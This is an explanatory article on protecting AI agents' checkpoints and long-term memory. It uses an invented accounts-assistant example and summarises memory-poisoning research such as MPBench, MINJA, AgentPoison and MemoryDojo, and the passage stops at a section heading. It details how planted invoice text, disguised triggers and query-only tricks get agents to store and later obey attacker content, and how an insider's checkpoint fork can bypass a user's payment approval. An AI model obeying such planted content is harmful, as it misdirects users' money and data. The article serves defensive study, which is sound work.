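# Protecting the Stored State and Memory of AI Agents: Poisoning, Encryption, Trust Labels and Isolation

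## What an agent stores, and who can reach it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in many steps, using tools to do things like read files, search databases, send emails and prepare payments. When the work runs over hours or weeks, the program has to save its progress and read it back later. The saved material shapes what the agent does next, so anyone who can change it can steer the agent. Anyone who can copy it also learns what users have told the agent. Engineers protect it mainly with encryption, partitions between users, separation between sessions, and labels that record how far to trust each memory.

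An agent needs storage because a language model retains nothing from one call to the next. A call leaves the model's parameters unchanged. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous only because the software around the model resends the whole conversation with every new message. By default, programs that call Anthropic's Claude models must do the same. A beta feature lets Anthropic's service hold the conversation until five minutes after the thread's last request, but this copy is stored on Anthropic's servers, outside the model.

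According to Anthropic's documentation, the earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from Claude, because developers may write them themselves. This means the model has no private record to check the history against, so it treats whatever the storage returns as what happened.

In an invented example, a software company runs an accounts assistant for two client firms, North and South. Ana works at North and Ben at South. Each firm is a *tenant*, a customer organisation that shares the system with others but must not share data with them. On Monday Ana asks for the month's supplier payments. The assistant reads the invoices, matches them with purchase orders, drafts a payment list and stops for her approval, which she will give on Tuesday. Overnight the server restarts. To continue, the assistant needs the messages so far, the draft list, the next step, the invoice files and the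 credential for North's bank. All the data that a running agent needs to continue is its *agent state*.

### Context window, checkpoint and long-term memory

People use the word "memory" for three different things, and attackers reach them by different routes.

The *context window* is the text a model can take in during one call, including its instructions, the conversation, and any documents and tool results. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this the agent's working memory. The window has a fixed size, and LangChain's *Memory overview* notes that most models do poorly on very long contexts even when the text fits. Software therefore trims old messages or has the model replace them with a summary, which is called *compaction*. A bigger window would not remove the need for storage. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out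 that nothing in a window carries over by itself into a later *session*, a bounded period of work for one user.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of chosen parts of the agent state, from which a run can resume. Long-term memory consists of stored entries that later sessions can read. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, keeps the two in separate components. According to LangChain's *Persistence*, a checkpointer saves the state of a single thread, while a store holds data that any thread can use. A *thread* is one continuing conversation or task whose checkpoints share an identifier.

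LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of steps, and the checkpointer saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, at each boundary between steps. A graph with two steps in a row produces four checkpoints: an empty one at the start, one with the user's input, and one after each step. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a snapshot contains the current values of the state, the names of the steps to run next, the pending tasks, a timestamp and a pointer to the previous snapshot. Software can retrieve the latest snapshot by supplying the thread identifier, or an older one by also supplying a checkpoint identifier. For Ana's payments, Monday's last checkpoint contains the draft list and lists the approval step as the next to run.

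A store holds data that an agent can use across threads. LangChain's *Stores* describes entries that each have a *namespace* (a named partition, for example one per user), a key and a value. If Ana opens a new thread in December, it does not include the checkpoints from her November thread, but the software still finds her stored memories as long as it passes the same user identifier.

Two of LangChain's terms are easy to misread. It calls a thread's checkpointed state "short-term memory" because the state is limited to that thread, not because it expires quickly. Checkpoints accumulate until someone deletes them, and LangChain advises developers to prune them. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "short-term memory" for material that disappears when the session ends. The second term, LangGraph's "checkpoint namespace", identifies the graph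 or subgraph that produced a snapshot and does not separate one customer's data from another's.

A corrupted checkpoint affects the thread that resumes from it, whereas a corrupted memory can affect every later session that retrieves it. But checkpoints are the richer target in another respect, because they can hold uploaded files and retrieved documents in full. They also record which step comes next, so a change to a checkpoint can alter a run directly, without first influencing the model's output.

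### What long-term memory contains

LangChain borrows three kinds of memory from psychology: semantic memory for facts, episodic memory for past experiences and procedural memory for instructions. Dash and colleagues divide memory in nearly the same way, into factual, experience and procedural memory. In the accounts assistant, a fact might be that Ben approves all of South's payments above £5,000. An experience might be that a supplier's March invoice was rejected because it had no order number, and went through after the assistant asked for one. A procedure would be the steps of the month-end payment run, in order. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents (2026)* includes prerequisites, ordering constraints and stopping conditions in procedural memory, as well as sequences of actions.

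Dash and colleagues regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it directly governs execution. In accounting, however, stored facts can also be high-impact targets, since a false bank account number for a supplier will misdirect money even if the payment procedure is correct.

One kind of memory can also become another. Periodic summarising turns records of single episodes into general facts, a step that *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls fragile and hard to validate. For example, one unusual invoice can become a rule about the supplier.

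An agent can store the same content in several forms. *From Memory to Skills (2026)* lists raw interaction logs, networks of linked notes, graphs and hierarchical storage. Many systems extract short facts from conversations and save each as a small record. LangChain describes two ways to do this: a *profile*, one document about a user that the model rewrites at each update, and a *collection*, to which the model adds separate entries. The choice affects security because each rewrite of a profile blends another source into the same text, while a separate entry can carry a note of where it came from.

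Other agents keep plain text files, which the software may load in full. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that Dash and colleagues tested, adds a snapshot of its persistent memory to the system prompt (the standing instructions) at the start of each session. OpenClaw, the other agent they tested, retrieves memories only when it calls a search tool. Lin and colleagues mention MemT-1.0, which stores memory as a matrix of numbers that no person can read. Every update modifies the matrix, so correcting one fact first requires evidence about which updates produced it.

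*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agent memory, which evolves as the agent works, from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up passages of static knowledge and adds them to the prompt. Searching a document library therefore does not make it part of the agent's memory. If the assistant reads a price list that only North's staff edit and then writes a note, the note is memory, but the price list is still part of the library.

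### A store, a write function and a retrieval function

Dash and colleagues reduce all this to three parts. A memory system is a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, W, R), \qquad W: \mathcal{C} \to S, \qquad R: \mathcal{Q} \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}).$$

$S$ is the persistent store. The write function $W$ takes a context from the set $\mathcal{C}$ and produces an update to the store. The retrieval function $R$ takes a query from the set $\mathcal{Q}$ and returns a subset of the stored entries $\mathcal{E}$, where $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E})$ is the set of all such subsets.

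Suppose Ana writes, "From now on, hold invoices over £10,000 until the 25th." $W$ stores this as an entry in $S$. In December, a new session begins with the request "prepare the payments". $R$ returns the entry because it resembles the request, the software places it in the context window, and the assistant holds the large invoices. The model receives only what $R$ returns from $S$, and in the systems that Dash and colleagues describe, nothing checks where those entries came from.

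The model is deliberately small, and what it omits is as useful as what it contains. Hu and colleagues split writing into two operators, *formation*, which selects candidate memories from what has just happened, and *evolution*, which merges them with older entries, settles conflicts and discards material. An entry can therefore become false after an honest write. The retrieval function of Dash and colleagues also takes a query and nothing else, so it has no place for the identity of the person asking. Lin and colleagues add one. Where $M_t$ is the memory at time $t$, $\pi$ the requester and $\text{scope}(m)$ the set of those who may currently see entry $m$, they require for every query $q$ that

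$$R(q, \pi, M_t) \subseteq \{\, m \in M_t : \pi \in \text{scope}(m) \,\}.$$

In words, retrieval may return only entries that the requester is entitled to see. Relevance to the query does not enter into it.

A checkpointer is a simple case of the same scheme. Its $W$ copies the chosen state without filtering it, and its $R$ is an exact lookup by thread identifier. An attacker has no similarity search to exploit, but finding the right record depends entirely on the identifier.

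### Four properties that can fail

*Integrity* means that stored material reflects only what authorised people and processes put there, with the meaning and authority it had at the time. It can fail without anyone tampering with the database, as when a supplier's invoice includes a line about a new bank account and the assistant saves it as though Ana had confirmed it. Lin and colleagues stress that an authorised summariser can do similar damage by turning a user's tentative remark into an apparent fact.

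*Confidentiality* means that only those entitled to the material can read it. If a contractor copies a backup of the checkpoint database and finds North's payroll file and bank credential inside, confidentiality has failed even though every record is still correct.

A restored record can be authentic but out of date. *Freshness* is the property of being the current record and not a genuine older one. Suppose the assistant saves a checkpoint on Tuesday just after Ana's approval, and then pays the suppliers. If someone restores that checkpoint on Wednesday, payment is again the next step, and the assistant pays the suppliers twice. Encryption that detects alterations does not prevent this by itself, because the old checkpoint is unaltered.

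*Isolation* means that one tenant's or session's data neither appears in another's work nor influences it. If Ben asks what terms a stationery supplier usually offers, and a search over pooled memories returns the discount that Ana negotiated, both isolation and confidentiality have failed. Isolation can also fail without any disclosure. If the assistant applies Ana's rule about the 25th to South's invoices, Ben pays late even though he sees none of North's data.

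Lin and colleagues also use a set of four, but with availability and governance in place of freshness and isolation. Availability means that legitimate memory remains usable. It matters here mainly because protection can reduce it, since a filter that discards legitimate entries damages the assistant too.

### Attacker positions

Which of these failures an attacker can bring about depends on what that person can reach.

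| Position | In the example | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of content the agent reads | A supplier who emails invoices to North | Put any text into an invoice, email or web page; repeat it across documents; study the agent's public documentation | Open or edit the store; change the system prompt; write as Ana; observe the agent's intermediate reasoning |
| Another ordinary user | Ben at South | Talk to the assistant at length under his own login; cause writes to any memory his sessions share with others; phrase questions to draw out other people's entries | Open the database; log in as Ana; reach North's entries where storage and retrieval keep the tenants apart |
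| Someone who can write to the database | A thief with a stolen database password | Insert, edit, delete or swap memories and checkpoints; put back an old copy; in most set-ups also read whatever lacks encryption | Forge a valid encrypted record without the key; take back payments already made |
| Insider with the rewind function | A support engineer at the company that runs the assistant | Resume a thread from any checkpoint still on file; start a branch with changed values; mark a step as already done | Overwrite the original checkpoints through this function; take back payments already made |

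The supplier's position is the weakest and the easiest to obtain. Dash and colleagues study only this position. They exclude attackers who can modify memory directly or act as users, and systems in which several users share a store, so their success rates don't apply to Ben, the thief or the engineer. Lin and colleagues group attacks by the access each requires. AgentPoison requires the attacker to be able to write to the text the agent retrieves from, MINJA requires only ordinary queries, and eTAMP requires only control over a web page the agent visits. Lin and colleagues caution that the attacks' success rates can't be compared directly because they come from different protocols.

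What Ben can do depends almost entirely on how the operator has arranged the store. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents (2026)* rates the risk of exposing private data as highest where several users share one namespace. If the store is soundly partitioned, Ben can do no more than an ordinary customer.

The engineer's position is the least familiar, because the rewind function is an ordinary debugging aid. LangChain's *use time travel* describes two uses for it. A *replay* resumes from an earlier checkpoint and runs the later steps again, including model calls and requests to outside services. A *fork* also resumes from a checkpoint, but with changed state, and leaves the original history intact. If the approval step comes after the chosen checkpoint, a replay stops there again and Ana gets a second chance to object. A fork can bypass her, because LangGraph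 lets the caller attribute the change to a chosen step and then continues the run from whatever follows it. An engineer who attributes the change to the approval step goes straight to payment, using genuine records and the operator's own keys.

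## How outside content gets written into an agent's memory

A supplier who emails invoices to North cannot access the assistant's memory store, but the assistant reads those invoices and can access the store. *Memory poisoning* means causing an agent to store content that serves an attacker and affects later sessions. The agent saves this content itself during ordinary work. Dash and colleagues define an attack by the text the attacker plants, the route by which the agent comes to save it, and a target instruction $t$ that the attacker wants in memory. The write succeeds if the store afterwards contains $t$ or a paraphrase of it.

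If Ana mistypes a payment date and the assistant saves it, the memory is false but not poisoned, because there is no attacker. A thief who edits an entry with a stolen database password does plant hostile content, but he bypasses the agent, so the relevant protections are encryption and access control. Some papers, such as AgentPoison, also call this memory poisoning.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes MemoryTrap, a method of getting attacker-controlled content into the persistent memory of Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. The flaw has since been fixed.

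### Three neighbouring attacks

*Prompt injection* places instructions in material that a model is only supposed to read, such as a web page or an email. In a program without memory, the damage is limited to that request. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, points out that persistent memory removes this limit, because one accepted falsehood comes back in every later session that matches it. For example, a line in an invoice that makes an assistant put that invoice at the top of today's payment list is prompt injection. If the assistant also saves a rule to do so every month, the attack is memory poisoning as well. Memory poisoning doesn't require prompt injection, since a false statement can poison a memory without instructing anyone to do anything.

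Attackers can also poison a document collection that software searches to answer questions. The collection stores their text verbatim, whereas an agent's memory usually contains what the agent chose to keep, often shortened or reworded. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemPoison* that earlier research wrongly treated the two alike. If the assistant copies a false price from North's price list into its own notes, correcting the list will not fix the copy.

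An attacker who poisons training data adds examples that change the model's parameters, so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a chosen trigger. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that memory records affect the model only when the software places them in the prompt as examples. The same model behaves normally when its memory store is clean.

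### Written, retrieved and used

A planted claim has to get through three stages before it does any harm. The agent must store it, the software must retrieve it for a later request, and the model must act on it. The chance of success is therefore a product:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{written}) \times \Pr(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times \Pr(\text{used} \mid \text{written and retrieved}).$$

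Suppose an invoice footer falsely states that stationery orders come in boxes of twelve. The assistant may never save the footer. If it does, Ana's question in December may be about tax, so the assistant retrieves other entries. Or it may retrieve the footer entry, but the entry has no effect because Ana has just attached an order form that gives the number as ten.

Making planted text easier to retrieve can make an agent less likely to store it, and the agent's own rewriting can make the text harder to retrieve. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, ran four published attacks against four memory systems on 100 cases. These attacks adapt the planted text to the questions the attacker expects, so that a later search will find it. The agents stored 59.4% of the attacks without this adaptation and 47.3%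 with it. Later searches found the planted text 93.1% of the time when the researchers put it straight into the store, but 77.9% of the time when the agent's writing step had processed it first.

These losses protect a system less than they seem to, because an attacker can plan for them. Zang and colleagues built an attack method that tests a text against all three stages on local copies of such systems, then revises it for whichever stage it fails. The method changed later behaviour 19.1 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier attack.

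### Four ways an agent comes to write

Dash and colleagues identify four *write channels* into long-term memory. They separate them by what starts the write and what decides its content.

In the explicit-instruction channel, the agent saves information because a command tells it to. When Ana types "remember that we pay on the 25th", the assistant stores what she said. But a stationery supplier's invoice could also contain an instruction to remember that North likes to see this supplier first on the list. The model receives Ana's messages and the invoice as one sequence of text, with no structural boundary between commands and material to be read, so it can obey the invoice's instruction as if Ana had typed it. The surrounding software makes this worse by putting every source in the same context window and by not checking entries before writing them to the database. In a variant of this attack,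 the instruction takes effect only if the user says something like "yes". The assistant asks Ana whether the totals look right, and her agreement triggers the write.

The second channel is a standing write policy. A system prompt may tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant or important, as OpenClaw's did in the version that Dash and colleagues examined. Under such a vague policy, the assistant saves the footer about boxes of twelve because it looks useful, even though the footer doesn't address anyone or ask for anything. Models are also unreliable at telling which source a statement came from when several sources share a context window, so they may give as much weight to a supplier's claim as to Ana's. Attackers can exploit the same policy with a document laid out as the record of a finished task, including a method and a successful result. The agent may save it as a precedent and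 copy it later.

When a conversation reaches a length limit or the session ends, compaction writes a summary of it to memory. If three supplier documents each mention, in different words, that small orders need no delivery note, the model treats the repetition as a sign of importance and keeps the claim in the summary, but it may well leave out that only suppliers made it. Compaction prompts typically don't include an instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. The sender can also influence the timing, since long attachments can trigger compaction while the claim is still in the context window.

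Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. For example, a supplier's instructions might lead the assistant to open an online delivery calendar before it matches the invoices. If the payment run succeeds, the assistant saves the whole sequence, including the calendar step, as its month-end routine. HERMES stores such procedures without any inspection. It also revises them after use and counts every step that ran without an error as validated, so later steps can come to depend on the calendar.

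The same kind of information can enter memory through different channels. If Ana asks the assistant to turn Tuesday's run into a procedure, the channel is explicit instruction, because her request both starts the write and determines what it contains.

Dash and colleagues also sort planted content by how visible it is. *Strong-signal* content has features that a detector could find in the raw text, such as a command to remember something, a condition attached to the user's reply, or the same claim repeated across documents. *Weak-signal* content reads like a legitimate fact, record or procedure. The line about listing a supplier first is strong-signal, and the footer about boxes of twelve is weak-signal. The labels don't indicate how harmful the content is. A plausible but false bank account number is weak-signal, but it could cost North a lot of money.

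### How often the writes succeed

To measure this, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Five classes of attack have 600 cases each, and the attack on procedures has 240. In each case the agent does a task that exposes it to planted content, such as reading a file or an email. A separate language model then checks whether the agent's memory contains the target instruction. In a new session, a related question tests whether the agent's behaviour reflects that instruction.

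The benchmark's "attack success rate" measures only how often the attack writes an entry to memory. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of those successful writes in which the entry influenced the later session, so it measures retrieval and use together. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that worked from start to finish.

Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default settings. Averaged over the attack classes, the planted instruction reached memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. When it reached memory, it influenced the later session in 17.40% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.70% on HERMES. The "both" columns in the table are the products of the two measured rates.

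| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: influence if written | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: written | HERMES: influence if written | HERMES: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Command tied to a user's reply | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
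| Plausible false fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past task | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Step inserted into a procedure | Weak | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |

The footer is an example of a plausible false fact. On HERMES, about 27 in 100 attempts to plant such a fact changed what the agent did later ($0.6450 \times 0.4212 \approx 0.27$). On OpenClaw, about one in 200 did ($0.0833 \times 0.0593 \approx 0.005$). HERMES was about eight times as likely as OpenClaw to write the false fact to memory, and an attempt was about 55 times as likely to change its later behavior.

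The software accounts for this gap, since the model was the same. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that a few long documents soon reach. Its start-of-session snapshot also loads a stored falsehood into the model's context whatever the user asks, whereas OpenClaw has to search for it. The benchmark can't be used to measure how much each of these differences contributes, because the two agents differ in all of them. Excluding the procedure attack would raise HERMES's write rate slightly, to 68.3%, so OpenClaw's lower average isn't explained by its lack of a channel for turning experience into procedures.

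Write rates can be misleading within a single agent too. On OpenClaw, a command tied to the user's reply was written to memory nearly four times as often as a plain command, but their final rates were similar, at 9.4% and 8.1%.

The figures come from one model, and other models might behave differently. For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues also skipped the tool call that would normally fetch the planted text. They gave the agent the text directly, in a labelled block that they told it to treat as untrusted. The warning could make attacks harder than in real use, but they could also be easier because the agent always received the planted text.

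### What detectors miss

Planted content arrives in the same documents as prompt injections, so a company might expect its injection detectors to stop both. Dash and colleagues tested four of these detectors. PIGuard and CommandSans use small classifiers, DataFilter uses a language model with 8 billion parameters, and PromptArmor uses one with 70 billion. A false alarm here means flagging a harmless text.

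| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught | Weak-signal caught after retraining or adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% | n/a |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 42.34% |

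PromptArmor was the best of the three detectors, but its detection rate fell from 84.44% on strong-signal content to 42.50% on weak-signal content. Adapting it to memory poisoning made it slightly worse overall. Adaptation helped the other two somewhat. PIGuard caught far more weak-signal content after retraining, though its false alarm rate rose to 5.33%, and CommandSans cut its false alarm rate from 45.00% to 8.67%. All three still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because training a detector on the wording of attacks does little to help it recognize attacks worded like ordinary business.

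Karunanidhi tested this explanation with the simplest attack he could construct. To LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, he added short exchanges that stated wrong facts in everyday language, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. The exchanges contained no commands or triggers, and he did not tune them to make the search find them. The memory system screened every write in four stages. The same screening caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections, but it refused none of the 360 false memories. These made up 1.2% of the stored material, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

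The 1.2% figure makes the drop sound stranger than it is, because the attacker knew what the agent was likely to be asked and planted three false exchanges for each question. Karunanidhi's company makes the memory system under test, but a result this unflattering gives little reason to suspect bias. The main finding is the zero. Right and wrong numbers of playlists look the same in text, so a filter that reads only the text would need to have the correct number already to tell them apart. Similarly, the accounts assistant can't tell from an invoice's wording whether the bank details are correct. Someone has to compare them with a source the sender doesn't control, such as a verified register of suppliers.

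### Poisoning through questions alone

In all these attacks the planted text comes from outside, but Ben has his own login and can talk to the assistant directly. MINJA, an attack designed by Dong and colleagues, requires only this kind of access. The attacker sends ordinary queries and sees the answers, but cannot edit the memory or alter anyone else's messages. The attack assumes that all users share one memory bank, so it would work against the accounts assistant only if North and South drew on the same store, or if Ben obtained a North login.

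The agents in these experiments save each query with the reasoning that answered it, and retrieve similar past queries as worked examples when a new one arrives. Suppose Ben wants questions about one supplier, Acorn, to produce answers about another, Birch. He asks a normal question about Acorn and adds a remark implying that Acorn's records are now stored under Birch. The agent repeats this link in its reasoning, looks up Birch and saves the exchange. Ben then asks more questions, shortening the remark each time, until the saved question looks innocent and only the saved reasoning contains the redirection. When Ana later asks about Acorn, the agent retrieves Ben's saved exchanges because the questions are similar, and follows their example by looking up Birch.

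Dong and colleagues tested this attack on a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended reasoning for storage, and the agents then followed that reasoning on 76.8% of the victims' later queries. The researchers call the second figure the attack success rate. It measures changed behaviour, so it is not comparable with the MPBench rate of the same name, which measures writes to memory.

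The attack's success depends on what else is in memory. When the number of ordinary queries in the same experiments rose from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on the MIMIC-III hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another set, eICU. It hardly changed on the shopping tasks. Dong and colleagues suspect that MIMIC-III questions are so short and so alike that harmless records crowd out the planted ones.

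Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, retested MINJA on a health-records agent and found a much steeper fall in the attack's success rate. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, those rates dropped to 6.67% and 0%.

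The attack weakened at a different stage with each model. With GPT-4o-mini, the attacker succeeded in planting the reasoning in only 26.67% of attempts, down from 100%. With Llama, planting still succeeded nearly every time, but the agent's later answers no longer followed the planted reasoning. Retrieving more entries undid part of the benefit. When the software supplied ten past records instead of three and the attacker sent four queries instead of two, success rose again to 38% and 27.27%. Sending four queries without retrieving more records had made no significant difference.

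Sunil and colleagues infer that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way. Their evidence is thin because they used one pair of patients and at most four attack queries, where Dong and colleagues generally used fifteen, and they matched queries by counting differing characters instead of comparing meaning. Volume may also matter less than relevance. The ordinary queries that Dong and colleagues added never mentioned the victim, and they gave little protection on two of the three datasets. In the retest, the small set of entries that nearly stopped the attack included two correct ones about the right patient. If so, a supplier that North has paid for years is fairly safe, but a new one with no history is exposed.

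Sunil and colleagues also built a defence around a *trust score*, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how reliable a candidate memory is. A guard, run on the same model as the agent, scores each candidate on factors such as the safety of its code and its relevance to the question. Further checks adjust the score, and the software stores the entry only if the result is high enough. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with the maximum score of 1.0, although 54 of those 82 were attacks.

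The score measured the model's confidence, which was high for well-phrased falsehoods. Filtering again at retrieval would not have removed any poisoned entries, because they had the same perfect score as the good ones. The design even compares answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which an accounts assistant in real use could rarely do.

### Memories that keep only part of what arrives

MINJA relies on the agent saving whole exchanges. Many memory systems instead extract the facts that seem important and reword them as separate entries. Wang and colleagues tested MINJA on three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, each loaded with 2,000 harmless entries. The attack succeeded in only 1% to 26% of attempts, because extraction dropped parts of the planted reasoning or scattered them over several entries. Some of the low success rate is due to the test itself, which by default allowed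 the attacker only one planted entry. Even when the store kept everything verbatim, MINJA succeeded in at most 45% of attempts.

AgentPoison, adapted to work through conversation, did little better. It pairs a false claim with an odd *trigger* phrase, and the claim is meant to be retrieved only when a later query contains that phrase. The extraction step often discarded the phrase as noise, saved it apart from the claim, or reworded it so that it no longer matched.

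Wang and colleagues then designed an attack to get past the filter. It joins the trigger and the claim in one meaningful sentence so that the extractor treats them as a single fact. It also makes the trigger look like a name, since models that reword text tend to leave names unchanged. The attacker tunes the trigger on a local model so that queries containing it will match the stored entry and others won't. This version succeeded in 77% to 95% of attempts on the same three systems. On Mem0, removing only the joining sentence reduced the success rate to zero. Selective storage therefore stops attacks that aren't designed for it, but it can also preserve an attack in a tidier form. The attacker must still get the trigger into a later query, for instance by hiding it in a document that the victim asks the agent to summarise.

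Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on which model decides what to store. Wang and colleagues ran their attack on HERMES with seven models, presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's own preference. It succeeded every time with three of them, in 71% of attempts with GPT-5.4 and in 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from memories that other software had written, the attack succeeded in 88% of attempts. In this test, the model was much better at refusing to save a bad entry than at ignoring one already in memory. However, harmful medical advice is easy to notice, and a cautious model would have less reason to reject a changed delivery date or account number.

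A stricter filter can also block genuine updates, which memory needs when the world changes. In *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show why it is misleading to test only whether memory accepts updates or only whether it resists attacks. Software that saves everything does well on ordinary memory benchmarks, which contain no attacks, and software that never revises a fact does well on poisoning benchmarks, which don't check for genuine updates. They therefore count an answer only if it is correct and the evidence the agent selected was complete, up to date and free of planted content. By that measure, none of the existing memory systems and defences they tested was more robust than a plain language model prompted to manage the memory. Training the model on a mixture of changes, attacks and ordinary messages more than doubled its overall score, but many errors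 remained, and the attacks did not adapt to the defence.

Suppliers sometimes change banks, and a real notice of a new account can match a fraudulent one word for word. An assistant that refuses both will keep paying into an account the supplier has closed.

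## What a poisoned memory does after it is stored

Suppose a supplier's invoice has led the accounts assistant to save a false note that North wants every payment list copied to an outside address. In December Ana asks for the month's payments, the software retrieves the note, and the assistant sends a copy to that address. The same thing happens in January. This is *persistence*, meaning that the entry the attack created stays in the store and later sessions keep retrieving it.

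When the December session ends, the assistant also saves a record of its work that mentions copying the payment list to that address. The supplier did not write this second entry, but the entry supports the same behaviour. *Propagation* means that later sessions write new entries containing the poison, or rewrite harmless entries so that they contain it.

Persistence ends when an administrator deletes the false note or the note expires. The December record survives because it has a later date and looks like an accurate log of what the assistant did, and is one. To undo propagation, the administrator has to find every entry derived from the note, which requires a record of the memories each session used. The operator could also stop a session from writing to memory once it has read a doubtful entry, but the assistant would then lose that session's legitimate work too.

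Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured the two effects separately. For each session $t$ after the poisoning, let $o_t = 1$ if the retrieved text includes a poisoned entry from the original write, and $d_t = 1$ if it includes one that a later session wrote or altered. A session that retrieves any poison then falls into one of three groups:

$$(o_t, d_t) = (1,0)\ \text{persistence only}, \qquad (0,1)\ \text{propagation only}, \qquad (1,1)\ \text{both}.$$

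With a plain attack text, persistence alone accounted for 60% to 82% of poisoned retrievals, depending on the memory system, while propagation alone never accounted for more than 8.01%. When the researchers tuned the text to each memory system, derived entries became much more common, appearing in 37% of poisoned retrievals on Graphiti, the least affected system, and 63% on A-MEM, the most affected. Deleting only the original entries just before those A-MEM sessions would still have left nearly two thirds of them exposed to poison.

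The benchmark probably understates propagation in some real systems. It excludes retrieved memories from the record each session saves, so a derived entry can come only from what the agent said and did, or from merging by the memory software. An agent that saves its whole context would also copy the retrieved entry directly.

### Following one poisoned tool result

MemoryDojo joins tasks from an older benchmark, AgentDojo, into 155 *trajectories*. Each trajectory is a series of sessions that share one memory, with one task per session. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from one area: office work, travel, banking or Slack messaging. Another 31 mix the four areas. The last 31 use the same mixed tasks but begin with a memory full of harmless conversations. Each trajectory has between 3 and 60 task sessions.

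The researchers add the attack text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and don't intervene again. The text is meant to make the agent take a specific action, such as transferring $10 to a given account, sending a predetermined email or recommending a particular hotel. The later totals exclude behaviour in the session that contains the poisoned result, so they count only attacks that work through memory.

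A language model judges whether the poison reached the store, whole, reworded or in part, and whether each later session retrieved any of it. Yang and colleagues then measure behaviour in two ways. Number the runs from 1 to $N$. For run $j$, let $n_j$ be the number of sessions after the poisoned one, and $a_j$ the number of those in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim. The share of trajectories affected and the share of later sessions affected are

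$$\mathrm{BR} = \frac{\text{number of runs with } a_j \ge 1}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{BRT} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_N}.$$

If the agent misbehaved in exactly one of 20 later sessions in every trajectory, BR would be 100% and BRT would be 5%. The agent may need only one session to make a fraudulent bank transfer.

The five memory systems store different things. A-MEM keeps linked notes on whole sessions. Graphiti builds a graph of entities and their relations. Letta has a small core memory that is always in the context, plus searchable archives. Mem0 extracts short facts, and Memora links its extracted facts to fuller records of the sessions they came from. The table gives results for the 93 single-area trajectories with GPT-5.6 Luna, first with the plain text and then with the tuned text.

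| Memory system | Runs that stored the poison | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions affected | Trajectories affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% → 97.85% | 89.84% → 93.37% | 21.02% → 44.01% | 45.70% → 70.97% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% → 100.00% | 33.43% → 30.61% | 7.76% → 9.31% | 24.73% → 30.11% |
| Letta | 98.92% → 95.70% | 64.88% → 72.21% | 15.30% → 46.26% | 16.67% → 50.54% |
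| Mem0 | 60.75% → 77.42% | 56.70% → 71.65% | 7.90% → 21.02% | 14.52% → 39.78% |
| Memora | 97.85% → 98.92% | 86.18% → 92.81% | 20.38% → 29.76% | 38.71% → 66.67% |

Four of the systems stored nearly every plain attack, yet the share of trajectories affected ranged from 16.67% to 45.70% among them.

### Stored in full, retrieved a third of the time

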